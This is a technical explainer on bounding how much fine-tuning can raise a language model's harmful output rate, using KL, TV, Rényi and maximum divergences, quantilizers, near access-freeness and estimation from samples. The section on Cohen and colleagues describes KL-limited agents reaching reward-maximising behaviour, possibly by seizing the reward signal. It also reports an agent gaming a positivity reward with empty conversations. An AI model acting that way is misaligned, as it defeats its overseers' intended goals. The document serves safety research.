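If a developer gives a reward of 1 to harmful answers and 0 to harmless ones, the solution multiplies the probability of every harmful answer to a prompt by e^(1/λ), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the worst-case update described above, and its harmful output rate is the highest possible for its KL divergence. Rewarding harmless answers instead gives the lowest possible rate for the resulting divergence.

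Earlier analyses limited the gain in average reward by a multiple of the square root of KL, the same shape as Pinsker's inequality. Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace that limit with an equation. For any fixed prompt, the gain from the ideal solution is

gain = λ × [KL(P1‖P0) + KL(P0‖P1)]

In the example with p0 = 1% and K = 0.02, λ is about 0.77 and KL(P0‖P1) is about 0.013 nats. The formula gives 0.77 × (0.02 + 0.013), or about 0.026, the rise from 1% to 3.6%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to calculate the gain and KL(P1‖P0) from samples of the original model alone, so a developer can plot the best achievable reward against KL before training.

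They tested how close real methods come to this curve, using prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to draw harmful answers. The original model was Zephyr-7B. The reward came from a second model, trained on people's judgements of which of two answers was safer. They calculated the limit from 10,000 sampled answers per prompt and compared it with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and with best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Best-of-N lay on or near the limit at every value of N, up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it at every divergence tested and achieved only a fraction of the possible gain, even in the best runs from an extensive search over training settings.

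The experiment used graded rewards, so it did not measure a harmful output rate, but the best-of-N result is easy to derive for a yes-or-no reward. Suppose someone samples four answers to a prompt whose harmful output rate is 1% and returns a harmful one if there is any, choosing at random if there are several. The harmful output rate rises to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. The selected harmful answers keep their original proportions, so the divergence is exactly kl(0.039‖0.01), about 0.025 nats, and the harmful output rate reaches the exact ceiling for that divergence. A person could therefore produce the worst case with four samples and a judge.

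The ceiling probably overestimates the harmful output rate after ordinary fine-tuning. PPO and GRPO optimize for reward, yet much of the divergence they produced came from changes unrelated to reward. An update with no tendency to increase harm would presumably fall even further below the ceiling, though a measured divergence cannot establish that.

### Limits from the other order

Some measurements give KL(P0‖P1) instead. The data-processing inequality also applies in this order, so kl(p0‖p1) ≤ KL(P0‖P1), and the same halving search finds the allowed values of p1. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) describes this calculation for a related problem in statistics and gives refined versions of Pinsker's inequality that need no search.

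The refinement comes from using a better minimum for the second derivative. Between the two rates, 1/[u(1 − u)] is at least 1/u, and 1/u is at least 1 divided by the larger of p0 and p1. Integrating twice, as before, gives

kl(p0‖p1) ≥ (p1 − p0)² / (2 max(p0, p1))

With K now standing for KL(P0‖P1), solving for p1 leads to

p0 − √(2p0K) ≤ p1 ≤ p0 + √(2p0K) + 2K

The square root now contains p0, so when p0 is small, the limits shrink along with it. Before solving, the right side of the inequality is symmetric in the two rates, so these simple limits also hold for KL(P1‖P0), but the exact limits depend on the order of P0 and P1 in the divergence.

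Take KL(P0‖P1) = 0.001 nats and p0 = 1%:

| Method | Floor on p1 | Ceiling on p1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | none | 3.2% |
| Refined Pinsker | 0.55% | 1.65% |
| Exact | 0.62% | 1.51% |

A floor on the harmful output rate matters when someone claims that an update has removed a harmful behaviour. In this example, Pinsker's inequality allows a fall of 2.2 points from a rate of 1%, so it cannot rule out complete removal. The refined and exact floors show that more than half of the harmful output remains. The refined floor falls to zero once K reaches half of p0, or 0.005 nats here. The exact floor is still 0.16% at 0.01 nats and about 25 in a million at 0.05 nats, and it never reaches zero with the arguments of the KL divergence in this order.

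### The cost of removing harm in each order

Deleting every harmful answer from a model can take a surprisingly small KL(P1‖P0). *ThinkSafe* proves this for a safety filter that accepts a fraction α of the original model's answers to a prompt. For any new distribution R that contains only accepted answers,

KL(R‖P0) = −log α + KL(R‖P0 restricted to accepted answers)

The last term is zero only if the new model gives the original's accepted answers in their original proportions. The smallest possible KL divergence is therefore −log α, and at that minimum the total variation distance is 1 − α. If 1% of the answers to every prompt are harmful, deleting them all requires a divergence of at least −log 0.99, or 0.01005 nats. This is why the exact floor in the earlier table had fallen to zero by 0.02 nats.

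If the KL divergence is taken in the other order, removing harmful outputs completely makes it infinite, as in the three-answer example. The next table gives the smallest divergence needed to lower the harmful output rate from 1% to various levels.

| New harmful output rate | Least KL(P1‖P0) (nats) | Least KL(P0‖P1) (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0015 | 0.0019 |
| 0.1% | 0.0067 | 0.014 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.036 |
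| One in a million | 0.01004 | 0.082 |
| 0 | 0.01005 | infinite |

When p1 is well below 1%, each further tenfold cut in p1 adds about 0.023 nats to KL(P0‖P1), because the comparison model's harmful answers keep their weight of 1% while their log ratio grows by 2.3. In KL(P1‖P0), harmful answers have a weight of p1, which shrinks toward zero as they become rarer.

These are minimum KL divergences, and real safety fine-tuning can produce far larger ones. Suppose the original model gives a particular refusal to a prompt 5% of the time, and the updated model gives it every time. KL(P1‖P0) on that prompt is log 20, or 3.0 nats, however rarely the original model was harmful. Almost all of that would come from replacing other harmless answers with the refusal.

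A high initial rate of harmful responses also raises the minimum KL divergence. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, *ThinkSafe*'s method reduced Qwen3-0.6B's harmful response rate from 68% to 40%. Those rates imply a KL(P1‖P0) of at least 0.17 nats on those requests, again subject to sampling error. Eliminating the harmful responses would have required at least 1.15 nats.

The order of the two distributions also matters when the worry is that harm has increased. At a divergence of 0.5 nats and p0 = 1%, the exact ceiling on p1 is 22% if the measurement is KL(P1‖P0) but 42% if it is KL(P0‖P1). KL(P1‖P0) gives the lower ceiling because it averages over the updated model's outputs, which include new harmful answers at their full frequency, while the comparison model rarely produces those answers. A developer who wants to cap a rise in harm should therefore measure KL(P1‖P0), and an auditor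 who doubts that an update removed a behaviour should measure KL(P0‖P1). If both are measured, p1 must lie in both exact intervals, so the higher floor and the lower ceiling apply.

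## Bounding outputs that are very rare in the comparison model

Some harmful outputs matter even at very low rates, such as complete instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Suppose the comparison model produces such an answer once in a million draws, so p0 = 0.000001, and an update has KL(P1‖P0) = 0.01 nats. Pinsker's inequality limits p1 to about 7.1%. Inverting the binary KL exactly gives a tighter limit of 0.157%, still about 1,570 times p0. At a million prompts a day, the updated model could therefore give an average of about 1,570 such answers a day, compared with one from the comparison model.

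### Why a small KL divergence permits a large ratio

Pinsker's inequality is additive, so it allows the same 7.1-point rise however small p0 is. The exact ceiling does fall with p0, but very slowly. When p1 is small but much larger than p0,

kl(p1‖p0) ≈ p1 × [log(p1/p0) − 1]

The ratio p1/p0 appears only inside a logarithm, and the small number p1 multiplies that logarithm. If the harmful answer starts out a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, the ceiling at 0.01 nats only halves, to 0.08%. That is about 800,000 times p0. Raising the answer's probability from one in a billion to 1% can require as little as 0.151 nats. The divergence in the three-answer example, where fine-tuning made the model safer, was nearly as large, at 0.131 nats.

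Guaranteeing that a rate of one in a million rises no more than tenfold requires a KL(P1‖P0) of at most 0.000014 nats. A KL(P0‖P1) of 0.01 nats would allow p1 to reach about 1%.

### Divergences that limit ratios

The maximum divergence is the largest log ratio that any single answer attains:

D∞(P1‖P0) = max over answers y of log [P1(y) / P0(y)]

If it equals D, then P1(y) ≤ e^D P0(y) for every answer. Adding this up over the harmful answers gives

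p1 ≤ e^D p0

If p0 is one in a million, p1 is at most 1.01 in a million for D = 0.01 and 2.7 in a million for D = 1. This upper bound shrinks in proportion to p0, which no KL bound does. If D is instead the maximum divergence in the other order, it gives a lower bound, p1 ≥ e^−D p0.

Rényi divergence lies between KL and the maximum divergence. For an order α greater than 1,

D_α(P1‖P0) = [1/(α − 1)] × log Σ P0(y) [P1(y)/P0(y)]^α

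It approaches KL(P1‖P0) as α falls to 1 and the maximum divergence as α grows. To turn it into a limit on p1, consider only the harmful answers, weighted by P0. Their average ratio is p1/p0, and the average of the α-th powers is at least the α-th power of the average. The harmful answers therefore contribute at least p0 (p1/p0)^α to the sum, and the whole sum equals e^((α−1)D). Solving for p1 gives

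p1 ≤ (e^D p0)^((α−1)/α)

Radić and colleagues use this inequality in their proofs about unlearning. With D = 0.01 and α = 10, the ceiling is 4.0 in a million. With α = 2, the exponent is one half and the ceiling rises to about 1,000 in a million.

Chi-squared divergence gives a better limit than that at order 2. It is the sum of squared differences, each divided by the comparison model's probability:

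χ²(P1‖P0) = Σ [P1(y) − P0(y)]² / P0(y)

The difference p1 − p0 is the sum of P1(y) − P0(y) over harmful answers. Writing each term as [P1(y) − P0(y)]/√P0(y) times √P0(y) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

p1 ≤ p0 + √(χ² p0)

For χ² = 0.01, the upper bound is 101 in a million. The order-2 Rényi divergence equals log(1 + χ²), so both formulas start from the same information. However, the Rényi derivation drops the harmless answers' contribution to the sum.

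The (ε, δ) form, familiar from certified unlearning, tolerates a few large ratios. Choose a threshold ε and let δ be the updated model's probability of giving an answer whose log ratio exceeds it. Harmful answers below the threshold have a combined probability of at most e^ε p0, and those above it at most δ, so

p1 ≤ e^ε p0 + δ

This bound keeps rare harmful outputs rare only if δ is about as small as p0. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, as in the earlier certified unlearning example, the ceiling is about 0.1%, or 1,000 times p0.

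*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) derives a bound of this form from KL by assuming that the log ratio is nearly always close to its average. Measuring KL does not show that this assumption holds. For example, in the update that raises p0 from one in a million to 0.157%, the log ratio averages 0.01, but it is −0.0016 for every harmless answer and 7.36 for every harmful one.

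| Guarantee | Ceiling on p1 | Per million, for p0 = 1 per million |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 0.01, Pinsker | p0 + √(KL/2) | 70,700 |
| KL of 0.01, exact | largest p1 with kl(p1‖p0) ≤ KL | 1,570 |
| χ² of 0.01 | p0 + √(χ² p0) | 101 |
| Rényi of 0.01, α = 10 | (e^D p0)^0.9 | 4.0 |
| ε = 0.01, δ = one in a million | e^ε p0 + δ | 2.01 |
| Maximum divergence of 0.01 | e^D p0 | 1.01 |

The bounds in each row require different assumptions about the two models. KL is never larger than the Rényi or the maximum divergence, and two models with a KL of 0.01 nats can have a maximum divergence of 5 nats.

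### Why ordinary training does not limit ratios

A bound on maximum divergence must hold for every possible answer, and the answer with the largest probability ratio may be too rare to appear in any sample. Developers therefore have to build the bound into the way the model produces answers. A KL penalty during training does not enforce such a bound, because it averages log ratios over sampled answers. If the probability of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, the answer will still almost never appear in a training batch, so the penalty will do little to prevent the increase.

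Safety fine-tuning is also meant to raise some ratios. Suppose the original model gives a certain stock refusal once in a million draws and the updated model gives it 90% of the time. That refusal alone makes the maximum divergence at least 13.7 nats. For harmful answers with a p0 of one in a million, the ceiling is then at least about 90%, which is useless even if those answers became rarer. Taking the maximum over harmful answers only would avoid this problem, but it would require specifying the harmful answers in advance.

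A finite limit may not exist when the comparison is a retrained model. Radić and colleagues study unlearning algorithms that receive only the trained model and the data to be forgotten, as many methods based on gradient ascent do. Two training sets can produce the same model but very different retrained models once the same few examples are removed. The algorithm receives identical inputs in both cases, so its output cannot be close to both retrained models. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, they show that no such algorithm can keep the Rényi divergence below a fixed finite value on all datasets while leaving the model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to forget. The result concerns distributions over models and does not cover language models, but these methods lack the same information when applied to language models.

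### Quantilizers

Optimisation can make rare outputs common. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that an extremely capable system pursuing a fixed, imperfect goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe because causing great damage requires competence; limiting the system's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

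A quantilizer limits optimisation by capping each event's probability at a fixed multiple of its probability under the base model. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites Taylor's 2016 work on the idea. The designer chooses a fraction q, say one tenth, and a way to score answers. The quantilizer keeps the best-scoring answers that together make up a tenth of the base model's probability, then samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. A designer can approximate this by drawing 1,000 answers from the base model and returning one at random from the best 100.

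Each kept answer becomes 1/q times as likely, and every other answer becomes impossible. The maximum divergence from the base model is therefore log(1/q), and p1 ≤ p0/q. The average of any non-negative measure of damage also grows by at most a factor of 1/q. For q = 0.1, the KL divergence is also log 10, or 2.3 nats. When p0 is one in a million, that KL value alone is consistent with a p1 of 20%, but the bound p1 ≤ p0/q limits p1 to ten in a million.

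Best-of-N sampling has a similar cap. It can return a harmful answer only if at least one of its N draws is harmful, so p1 is at most N × p0. With N = 10,000, the largest value Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested, the cap is 1%.

The cap restricts good answers as much as bad ones. If the base model produces an excellent solution once in a million draws, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 produces it at most ten times in a million. The guarantee covers only a single choice. A system that quantilizes separately at six successive steps, with q = 0.1 at each, can make an outcome a million times more likely if that outcome requires an unusual choice at every step. To keep the tenfold cap, the designer would have to quantilize over complete plans.

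### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues designed near access-freeness to limit copying of protected works. For each protected work C in the training data, they define a safe model that never had access to C. A model is k-near access-free if, on every prompt and for every C, its divergence from the corresponding safe model is at most k. They measure in bits, so with the maximum divergence

Pr[model copies C] ≤ 2^k × Pr[safe model copies C]

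A model that has never seen a long text is exponentially unlikely to reproduce it by chance, so the probability of copying remains negligible even with k = 20, which allows a millionfold increase.

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much compute, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and train one model on each half, q1 and q2. If each work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for that work. The combined model gives each answer the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Before rescaling, these probabilities sum to 1 − TV(q1, q2), where TV is the total variation distance, so the combined model gives any answer at most 1/(1 − TV) times the probability that either half-model gives it. In their example, each half-model outputs its own memorised text half the time, and the two otherwise behave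 identically. TV is then 0.5, the factor is 2, and the combined model never outputs either text.

Rescaling requires a sum over all possible answers, which is impractical for a language model. An alternative is to draw an answer from a model trained on all the data, accept it if the log ratio of its probability under that model to its probability under each safe model is at most k, and otherwise draw again. If the procedure accepts half of its draws, it takes two draws on average and the guarantee weakens by one bit. The distribution of accepted answers may differ from the original model's by a total variation distance of up to 0.5.

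In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025) proves that near access-free models can still allow verbatim copying. In one proof, he constructs a near access-free model, however small the bound k, from which a user can reconstruct the entire training set with enough queries. To illustrate, suppose a safe model answers every question with a fair coin flip, and a second model biases the flip for question i towards the i-th bit of a secret text. A maximum divergence of 0.01 nats lets the second model give the correct bit 50.5% of the time, so a user can learn each bit by repeating its question tens of thousands of times.

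Aloni Cohen's other proof concerns the combined model, whose k varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a prompt describes only the ideas of a protected work, and q1 always responds by reciting the work. The smaller of the two probabilities is then zero for every other answer, so rescaling raises the probability of the recitation to 1, however unlikely it was under q2. The bound still holds, but k is so large on that prompt that the bound gives no protection. The example uses a training algorithm designed to fail, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings.

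He also reviews other people's objections. One is that removing every duplicate and derivative of a work from one half of a huge dataset may be infeasible. Another, from some legal scholars, is that a copier cannot defend himself by showing that he would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else.

His own definition compares everything a user produces during an interaction to what the same user would have produced using a model that had no access to the work. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of each example, meets this definition if each protected work contributes to at most one training item. The probability of copying is then at most roughly e^ε × N times the probability without access, where N is the number of protected works that contributed to the training data. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, that factor is about 30 million, and he describes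 the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

For harmful outputs, the natural safe model is one trained without dangerous material, such as the filtered biology models of O'Brien and colleagues. The same bound applies, but p0 is much larger than in the copyright case. Copying means reproducing one particular text, whereas a harmful answer can take many forms, some of which a filtered model can still produce. A millionfold increase is harmless for long texts, but it would make an event with a p0 of one in a million certain.

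### Anchored Decoding

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, enforce a KL budget while the model is generating. They pair a large "risky" model, which may have memorised protected text, with a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method finds the distribution closest to the risky model whose KL divergence from the safe model is within an allowance. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' token probabilities:

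p*(token) ∝ p_safe(token)^w × p_risky(token)^(1−w)

A short numerical search finds the weight w that just meets the allowance. By the chain rule, the KL divergence over whole answers is then at most the sum of the allowances.

Two refinements change how the method uses its budget. Any unused budget carries over to later tokens, and the method deducts from the budget at the start if the risky model assigns much higher probability to parts of the prompt than the safe model does. The deduction makes the method rely on the safe model early in an answer, when copying tends to begin.

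He and colleagues tested the method on passages from 16 copyrighted novels and on requests for biographies. They mainly paired Llama 3.1 70B with a safe 1.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained. The table compares settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. Factuality is the share of claims in the biographies that a search supported. Fluency is a language model's score, out of 5, for the continuations of the novels.

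| Method | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Like Anchored Decoding, the earlier methods CP-Fuse and TokenSwap combine two models. Anchored Decoding generated text about 1.1 times slower than the large model alone. It can also suppress rare but harmless facts, because the two models' predictions differ on facts that only the large model has learned, just as they do on memorised text.

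The guarantee is much weaker than these results. He and colleagues tried allowances of 0.1 to 20 nats per token for answers of up to 200 tokens, which gives a 200-token answer a total budget of 20 to 4,000 nats. An event with a p0 of one in a million needs only 13.8 nats to become certain, so none of these budgets limits its probability.

The smallest budget does limit verbatim copying. Suppose the safe model would reproduce a 200-token passage with probability e^−600, or 3 nats per token. A KL budget of 20 nats limits copying of that passage to about 3.4% of draws. He and colleagues also describe a version that limits the maximum divergence by capping each token's probability at a multiple of the safe model's. With the same total budget, that version lowers the limit on the probability of copying to e^−580. In their tests, it had a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the KL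 version, but a worse one between copying and factuality. At total budgets of 600 nats or more, neither version's guarantee rules out copying this passage every time, so only experiments can show whether copying falls at those settings.

### When the base model only imitates a trusted one

A ratio limit gives a weak bound when p0 is high, and p0 may be too high if the base model imperfectly imitates a trustworthy person. Cohen and colleagues analyse reinforcement learning with a limit on the KL divergence from such an imitator. Suppose the person never takes a certain dangerous action, but the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. Training the imitator to predict the person keeps KL(person‖imitator)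 small, but safety depends on KL(agent‖person).

Their main argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, giving more weight to hypotheses that fit the data and have short programs. For any such hypothesis, another makes identical predictions until some event E first happens, after which it predicts that the person will do whatever maximises the agent's reward. No amount of data can distinguish the two until E happens. If the extra clause takes Δ bits to write, the altered hypothesis keeps at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.

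After E, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−Δ, so adopting that behaviour completely adds at most Δ × log 2 nats of KL divergence. If Δ were 20 bits, this limit would be 13.9 nats. The agent incurs this KL only once, however long it continues the behaviour, which is why Cohen and colleagues recommend limiting total KL instead of KL per token. More training data hardly helps, because although it makes the simplest remaining unprecedented event more complex, that complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

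A maximum-divergence limit of the same size would not prevent this behaviour, because the imitator assigns every sequence of reward-maximising actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the agent assigns it. A much tighter limit would keep the behaviour rare, but it would also rule out useful behaviour that is equally unlikely under the imitator.

The argument is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the agent can get it by seizing control of the reward signal. It also relies on an idealised imitator that no computer can run exactly. Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral-8x7B as both the base model and the student. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by another model, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20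 nats per conversation.

With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything, since an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, it moved partway towards the same pattern. A language model judge rated the base model's teaching above the agent's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers (about e^−10) would behave like this, so the agent's divergence from real teachers was probably above 10 nats even when its divergence from the imitator was not. The experiment supports the claim that agents can amplify simple behaviour that people would not show while diverging little from the imitator. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, and the result was unhelpful teaching rather than a catastrophe.

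KL still has an important advantage over total variation (TV) distance, because a finite KL(P1‖P0) rules out anything that is impossible under the base model. A TV limit of 0.01 lets an agent give 1% probability to an action that the base model never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a TV limit, the only actions that become more likely are those optimal for the flawed reward, even if the base model copies the trusted person perfectly. For language models, KL's advantage is mostly theoretical, because the standard softmax output gives every token a nonzero probability.

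Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator that can assign zero probability to some actions. It considers all sufficiently plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true hypothesis is among them, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so a KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1. The imitator leaves the remainder unassigned and asks a human for help with that probability. The combined model of Vyas and colleagues also takes the lowest of several probabilities, but it then rescales them to sum to 1, which is how an unlikely recitation became certain. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator at the scale of a language model.

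## Estimating the divergence from samples

The limits so far assume the divergence between two models is known, but testers of language models can only estimate it from samples. What they can conclude depends on their access to the models. Some can read the probability of any token under both models, while others see only the few most likely tokens, or only text.

### Averaging log ratios

A tester who can read token probabilities from both models estimates KL(P1‖P0) as follows:

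1. Draw a prompt x from the prompt distribution Q.
2. Sample an answer y from the updated model.
3. Add up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens under the updated model.
4. Feed the same prompt and answer to the comparison model and add up its log probabilities.
5. Subtract the second total from the first, which gives log[P1(y | x)/P0(y | x)].
6. Repeat n times and average.

To estimate KL(P0‖P1), the tester samples answers from the comparison model and reverses the subtraction of log-probabilities. Each repetition needs a fresh prompt, because answers to the same prompt are not independent draws from the joint distribution of prompts and answers. A tester who samples ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts should average within each prompt and treat the averages as 1,000 samples.

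This plain estimator is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average to the true divergence if the whole procedure were repeated many times, but it is noisy. In the three-answer example, where KL(P1‖P0) was 0.131 nats, the log ratio is 0.25 for the refusal, −0.80 for the harmless answer and −2.30 for the harmful one. The log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.39 nats, so an average over 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.04. A small sample can give a negative average, although a KL divergence is never negative.

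Reinforcement learning software often uses a variant that Schulman proposed in 2020, which adds r − 1 to each log ratio, where r = P0(y)/P1(y). Over the updated model's answers, r averages 1, so the addition averages zero and leaves the estimate unbiased. The sum is never negative, because log r is at most r − 1 for every positive r. However, the variant can be noisier than the plain estimator. In the three-answer example, its standard deviation is 0.67 nats and its variance is three times that of the plain estimator. The harmful answer, which the update made ten times rarer, has a term of 6.7 nats and supplies half of the average, yet 37% of samples of 100 answers contain no harmful answer. Successful safety fine-tuning makes some answers much rarer, which is when this variant does badly.

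The variant is also biased if the updated model gives zero probability to an answer that the comparison model can give. Suppose the updated probabilities are 0.90, 0.10 and 0, with the harmful answer last. The true KL(P1‖P0) is 0.157 nats, but the variant averages 0.057. The difference of 0.10 is the probability that the comparison model assigns to the harmful answer.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, recommend the Rao–Blackwellized estimator, named after a general method of reducing variance. The tester still samples answers from the updated model, but at each position calculates the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, then adds up the results over the answer. The plain estimator uses only the log ratio of the sampled token, whereas this one uses the average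 over all possible tokens. The estimator is unbiased and never negative, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than the plain estimator's. It requires little extra computation, because a model already calculates probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position.

To compare the estimators, they fine-tuned a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews to write positive ones, then estimated its divergence from the version before this fine-tuning. They used 512 prompts and repeated each estimate many times. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the estimates, in nats.

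| Estimator | One answer per prompt | Ten answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log ratio | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's non-negative variant | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| The same, with the addition weighted to minimise variance | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

With one answer per prompt, the Rao–Blackwellized estimator's standard deviation is about a third lower than the plain estimator's, so it needs roughly half as many answers for the same precision. Schulman's variant gave estimates that were too low and very noisy. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability in calculating P0/P1. The noise came largely from negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the fine-tuned model rarely wrote.

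This precision would not help bound the rate of harmful outputs at such a large divergence, because a KL(P1‖P0) of 4.6 nats is already enough to raise that rate from 1% to 100%.

Scoring only some positions in each answer would save computation, but the Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) suggests that it could easily miss the few positions where most of the divergence occurs. The paper compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and found almost no difference between their next-token distributions at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for another.

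### Why a sample average is not an upper limit

An unbiased estimate can still be far too low in most samples. Suppose the updated model gives certain answers with a total probability of 0.0001, and their log ratio is 300 nats. These answers add 0.03 nats to KL(P1‖P0), but a sample of 5,000 answers has a 61% chance of including none of them. If the other answers contribute 0.01 nats, most estimates would be near 0.01 nats when the true divergence is 0.04. With a comparison rate of 1%, the exact ceiling on the updated model's harmful output rate would then appear to be 2.7% instead of 4.9%.

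The usual standard error does not show whether a sample has missed the rare answers. Those answers raise the true standard deviation of the log ratio to about 3 nats, so the true standard error of the average is about 0.04 nats. In a sample without them, the standard deviation might be only 0.14 nats, which gives an estimated standard error of 0.002 nats.

Log ratios this large do occur. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* took harmful answers that Qwen2.5-14B had given to plain requests and measured their log probability under a version of the model that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Over the first 16 tokens, the log probability dropped by an average of 105.8 nats per token, or about 1,700 nats in all. If the original model gave such answers only once in 10,000 draws, they would add 0.17 nats to KL(P0‖P1). For a model trained with the paper's own method, the drop was 0.83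 nats per token, or about 13 in all, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the update.

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator does not remove the problem. It accounts for tokens that the sample did not draw, but not for what would have followed them. If both models begin a certain text with the same low probability and differ only in how they continue it, the estimate omits that difference unless a sample contains the beginning of that text.

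A better formula cannot solve this either. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage. If a quantity can take arbitrarily large positive and negative values, no method that works for every distribution can give a finite-length confidence interval for the quantity's average. As *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) explains, adding a component with weight far below 1/n to the distribution almost never changes a sample of size n, but it can move the average by any amount if the component's values are large enough.

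The argument carries over to language models. Given any pair of models, we can alter the updated one so that, five times in a million, it produces a text to which the comparison model assigns a probability of e^−20,000. This raises the KL divergence by about 0.1 nats, yet there is a 95% chance that 10,000 samples from the updated model don't include the text. A text even less likely under the comparison model would raise the divergence further and be no more likely to appear in the samples. Large negative values of the log ratio of the updated model's probability to the comparison model's don't cause the same problem, because the updated model produces answers with a log ratio below −t at most a fraction e^−t of the time. Large positive log ratios have no comparable limit, and an upper bound on the KL divergence has to allow for them.

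A valid limit therefore needs an assumption about the answers missing from the sample. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists several that suffice, including a known range, a known limit on the variance, and a condition on how quickly large values become rare. *Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs intervals under conditions of the last kind, without needing a bounded range. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) stresses that the tester must know a limit on the variance beforehand. Estimating the variance from the same sample doesn't help, since most of the variance also comes from the missing answers.

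With a known range, the tester can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent values is likely to fall below its true mean. The one-sided 95% margin is

(width of the range) × √(log 20 / (2n))

For a range of 300 nats and 10,000 samples, the margin is 3.7 nats, and reducing it to 0.01 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples. If the tester knew that the standard deviation was at most 3 nats, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality would give a margin of 0.13 nats at 10,000 samples. For ordinary models, testers can't justify a limit small enough to be useful. A decoding method that caps the ratio of the two models' probabilities, such as one version of Anchored Decoding, provides an upper limit by design.

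### Estimating total variation distance directly

The rare answers that make the KL estimate unreliable have a total probability of 0.0001 under the updated model, so they raise the harmful output rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, even if all of them are harmful. They contribute heavily to KL only because it multiplies their probability by the log ratio.

Total variation distance avoids this multiplication. It equals the sum of P1(y) − P0(y) over all answers that are more likely under the updated model. Dividing each term by P1(y) turns the sum into an average over that model's answers:

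TV(P0, P1) = average over y from P1 of max(0, 1 − P0(y)/P1(y))

The tester samples and scores answers as before but puts the two probabilities into this formula instead of taking the log ratio. In the three-answer example, a refusal gives 1 − 0.70/0.90, or 0.222, and the other two answers give 0. Refusals make up 90% of the answers, so the average is 0.20, the correct distance. Answers with log ratios of 300 nats and 20,000 nats each contribute 1, so the texts that added 0.03 nats to KL add only 0.0001 to TV.

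Each term in the sample average lies between 0 and 1, so the average has a guaranteed accuracy without any assumption about the two distributions, as *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) points out. By Hoeffding's inequality, the one-sided 95% margin at 10,000 samples is 0.012. If the average is 0.010, the tester can state with 95% confidence, without using Pinsker's inequality, that TV is at most 0.022 and that the updated model's harmful output rate is at most 2.2 percentage points above the comparison model's.

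Hoeffding's margin is the same whatever the average, so it is wider than necessary when the average is small. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) also gives Chernoff bounds for values between 0 and 1, some of which tighten as the average falls. In the sharpest version of the calculation, the upper limit is the largest m for which kl(average‖m) is at most (log 20)/n, and the halving search used earlier for harmful output rates finds it. For an average of 0.010 and 10,000 samples, this lowers the upper limit from 0.022 to 0.0126.

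Even when TV is estimated directly, KL sometimes gives a tighter bound. This can happen when an update changes the probability of every answer a little without making any one answer much more common. Suppose the log ratios are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, and KL(P1‖P0) is 0.02 nats. TV is then about 0.08. With a comparison rate of 1%, TV allows a rise to 9%, whereas the exact KL ceiling is 3.6%. The TV bound is looser because TV adds up all the small increases.

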